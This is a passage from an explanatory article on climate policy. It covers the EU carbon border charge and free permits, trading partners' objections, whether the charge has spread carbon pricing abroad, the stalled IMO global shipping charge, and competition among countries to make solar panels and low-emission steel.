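The border charge is supposed to make free permits unnecessary, at least for goods sold inside Europe. European industry has received free permits worth around €255 billion since 2013, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). But in July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the phase-out of free permits for industries covered by the charge from 2034 to 2038. Starting in 2028, it would also return 15% of the permits withdrawn because of the charge, according to Dwyer's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (2026). For the steel in the table, that return alone would lower the 2030 bill by about €8.

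In exchange, companies would have to draw up plans to invest as much in cutting European emissions as their free permits are worth. From 2031, they would receive a fifth of the permits only after proving they had made the investments and cuts. Under the proposal, the total cap would also fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year in 2031–2035 and 1.7% in 2036–2040, compared with 4.4% before. The environmental group WWF estimates that this would allow another 2 billion tonnes of emissions. Governments and the European Parliament still have to agree to the changes.

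Fear of foreign competition contributed. Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, wrote to the Commission in March calling the trading system an "existential risk" for important industries. Italy had asked for the system to be suspended. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to weaken it.

Early evidence suggests that steelmakers needed less help than they asked for. In *EU ETS amendments*, Neder (2026) cites a market survey in which the border charge and trading system coincided with price rises in January 2026 of €13 a tonne for flat steel and €9 for long steel, such as beams and bars. Steelmakers lost free permits worth about €230 million this year because of the border charge, which is less than €2 a tonne when spread over Europe's annual output of roughly 130 million tonnes. However, Neder writes for Sandbag, a think tank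 that campaigns for stronger carbon pricing, and a single month's prices are weak evidence. The EU was also preparing much tighter limits on steel imports, which would have raised prices anyway. Steelmakers have a more convincing case for help with exports, which a charge on imports does not protect.

On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the member states and Parliament agreed to strengthen the border charge by adding 417 products with a high steel or aluminium content from 2028. A European carmaker that bought expensive steel could otherwise lose sales to a foreign rival whose finished parts faced no charge. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), for a product to be added, carbon must account for at least 5% of its cost, imports must supply at least 10% of its EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.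 The value of imports covered each year should rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

The same deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Farmers had already complained about the cost of imported fertiliser, and France and Italy had asked for relief. Much of the levy's effect will depend on how often governments decide that circumstances justify an exemption. Both institutions must still formally adopt the agreement.

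### Objections from trading partners

Exporters see the charge as protection for European industry. Russia asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, the first step in a formal dispute. India and China have repeatedly called the charge unfair to developing countries, which did less to cause global warming. In a trade deal concluded in January 2026, the EU did not exempt India but promised to give it any flexibility later granted to another country. In August 2025, the EU had already promised the United States, which has far more bargaining power, that it would look for ways to ease the rules for American exporters.

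Such pressure has worked before. In 2012 the EU began to include long-haul flights in its trading system, but China and the United States objected so strongly that the EU suspended the plan within the year. The 2026 proposal would extend the system to departing flights that land within 5,000 km of central Europe. Dwyer notes that this leaves out flights to China and the United States.

The border charge has withstood more pressure than the charge on flights did. It began on schedule and is growing. It may be easier to defend because European importers pay it on goods entering the EU, while airlines would have had to pay for emissions over other countries and the open sea.

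### Whether the charge spread carbon prices

The EU deducts carbon prices paid abroad from its border charge, so a country that prices the carbon in its exports collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. The EU published detailed rules for this deduction in November 2026, and Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that they explicitly include Türkiye's new trading system. Supporters therefore credit the border charge with spreading carbon prices. The timing is consistent with this in some cases, but most of these countries had begun planning their carbon prices before the Commission proposed the charge in July 2021.

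| Country | Before the EU's proposal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Emissions monitoring and preparation for carbon trading in the 2010s | Climate law of July 2025 creates a trading system |
| India | Trading in energy-saving certificates from the early 2010s | Law of December 2022 allows carbon trading, with rules in 2023 |
| China | Regional pilot markets from 2013 and a national plan in 2017 | Steel, cement and aluminium join the national system in 2025 |

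China's case shows that timing can be a misleading guide to the European border charge's influence. China's national carbon market began trading on 16 July 2021, two days after the EU published its proposal, and clearly had other origins. The market's expansion in 2025 is more suggestive of European influence, because it added steel, cement and aluminium, which are all subject to the charge. But these industries are also among China's largest sources of emissions, and Chinese officials had planned for years to include them.

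A better test is how much each country stood to lose. About 40% of Türkiye's goods exports go to the EU, and Turkish ministers cited the border charge when they promoted the climate law. Türkiye had discussed the law for years, so the idea probably did not come from the charge, but the charge is a good explanation for why the government finally acted. The EU also recognises the resulting system, which gives Türkiye a direct financial return.

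China has much less at stake. Neder estimates that its exporters would owe €1.39 billion in 2034 if they made their goods with average Chinese emissions. They would recover some of this through higher European prices, leaving a net cost of €935 million. Only 0.8% of China's flat steel goes to the EU as covered goods, so to collect the charge on each of those tonnes itself, the Chinese government would have to impose a carbon price on about 125 tonnes. Exporters can deduct very little for China's present carbon price, because firms receive most permits free.

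A cheaper option for Chinese firms is to send Europe their cleanest products and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder finds that this would cut the fees to €303 million, and that higher European prices would then leave the exporters €147 million better off than before the charge. Total emissions need not fall, since other customers would receive the dirtier steel. Europe's recent shift towards low-emission Indian steel may partly be the result of similar sorting.

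India lies between the two. European demand matters to some of its steelmakers, but its carbon market grew out of an existing efficiency scheme and also serves domestic energy goals. The border charge may have influenced which industries the government included and how carefully it measures their emissions, but nobody has yet shown that India would not have created the market without the charge.

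Norway and Iceland will apply the border charge from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). This adds to the countries applying the charge but doesn't show carbon prices spreading, because both countries have been in the EU's emissions trading system since 2008. The evidence so far supports a modest claim that the charge speeds up and shapes carbon pricing in countries that sell a lot to Europe.

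### A charge on every ship

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and no country can easily regulate them alone. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register nearly half the world's merchant tonnage, and an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register in another. A worldwide charge removes this problem because it applies equally to every shipping line, and ports can detain a ship that breaks the rules.

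In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, approved a draft of such a charge. The draft set two limits on emissions per unit of energy that would tighten every year. For 2028 they were 4% and 17% below a reference level close to that of ordinary fuel oil. A ship that burned fuel at the reference level and emitted 10,000 tonnes that year would pay $380 a tonne on the 400 tonnes above the looser limit, or $152,000, and $100 a tonne on the next 1,300 tonnes, or $130,000. The total of $282,000 averages only $28 a tonne, but an owner who switched to cleaner fuel would save $380 on each of the first 400 tonnes avoided. The money would have gone to a fund for cleaner shipping, partly in developing countries.

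Adopting the global charge on shipping emissions in October 2025 required a two-thirds majority. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, and that governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49.

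This was a climate club in reverse, because the American government threatened penalties to push willing countries away from a carbon price. A small state that favoured the charge would gain little from its own vote and could lose a great deal in trade. The same threat had worked for the ozone treaty because the largest economies supported it.

The opposition came mainly from oil producers, who would lose fuel sales, and from an American government opposed to carbon charges in general. Rivalry between shipping companies doesn't explain the failure, since all of them would have paid. In early September 2026 the draft was still largely intact after another round of talks (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*), but the IMO's meeting in London that ended on 4 December again failed to adopt it. The World Resources Institute (2026), in *Another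 Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, reports that most countries supported the core design and that a handful prevented progress. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, preferred to seek a compromise rather than force a vote.

Delegates will instead negotiate a new text in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how the outline is weaker. It begins with a single limit, to be split in two at an unspecified date, and leaves the size of the cuts open. Shipping companies that missed the limit could invest in their own clean projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return. The charge would then be less of a cost to them, and small island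 states would probably receive less, since companies would choose profitable projects. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

A large ship lasts about 25 years, so one ordered during the delay could still be burning oil in the 2050s. Some ships already pay, because the EU has charged those that use its ports since 2024, whatever flag they fly. Container ships can reduce the bill by unloading at a port just outside Europe, so the EU keeps a list of nearby ports where stopping doesn't lower the charge. The list addresses the most obvious form of leakage but can't replace a worldwide rule.

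### Competing to sell clean technology

Some American coolant makers wanted stricter rules on HFCs because they sold the replacements. Solar panel makers now have the same motive in energy policy, on a much larger scale. The renewable energy agency IRENA estimates that between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity fell by about 90% for new solar plants and about 70% for new onshore wind, while the cost of battery storage fell by 93%. Most new wind and solar plants now produce electricity more cheaply than a new fossil-fuelled plant would.

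The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, as manufacturers have learned from building them. After ten doublings, a panel that once cost $100 would cost 0.8¹⁰ × $100, or about $11. Whoever buys the early, expensive panels lowers the price for everyone who buys later. This is an external benefit, and countries acting separately are likely to provide too little of it, just as they cut too few emissions.

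Rivalry between countries can correct that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1 billion solar programme would save each of ten countries $200 million through cheaper panels. The savings would total $2 billion, but no country would pay $1 billion to save itself $200 million. If a country also hopes to earn $900 million by exporting panels, it goes ahead. Three countries may invest with the same hope, but only one can win the export market. The other two will lose money, but all ten countries will still get cheaper panels.

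From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid, and electricity customers paid for it through a surcharge. German panel makers boomed. Chinese rivals expanded with help from their government, and by 2012 the German firm Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, was insolvent. China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels and their main components, but its manufacturers have lost billions of dollars in price wars. Pakistan, which had no comparable solar programme, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of all its existing power stations, mainly because grid electricity had become so expensive.

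None of the countries involved had to trust another to keep a promise, so this kind of progress is less fragile than a carbon treaty. Ritchie's argument for cheap substitutes relies on the same advantage. But a government that subsidises clean technology to win an industry may lose interest when another country wins it. The United States put 100% tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024 and ended many of its own clean-energy subsidies in 2025. Tariffs protect local factories but make the switch from petrol slower and more expensive. Countries that sell oil and gas also compete for customers, as the shipping talks showed.

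Some exporters may come to see strict rules as an opportunity. Advocates quoted in Eco-Business' *Asia urged to put own interests, not geopolitics, first* argue that a strong shipping charge would benefit Asian shipbuilders because they could sell the new vessels. China, South Korea and Japan build more than nine-tenths of the world's ships by tonnage. But South Korea and Japan also depend on American protection and trade, so the prospect of more ship orders may not decide how they vote.

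Steel and cement have had no equivalent of the German solar programme, because few customers will pay extra for a cleaner version of the same material. The border charge could create a first market. The Chinese company Baowu has built a plant in Zhanjiang that can make a million tonnes of iron a year and is designed to use hydrogen. Neder calculates that if Baowu mixed this iron with an equal amount of scrap, the plant could supply almost all the flat steel covered by the charge that China now sends to Europe. If several companies competed for that market, their costs might fall with practice, as solar panel makers' costs did. But the market is only 2.5 million tonnes, and steelmakers would have more reason to invest if Europe ended free permits in 2034 rather than 2038.
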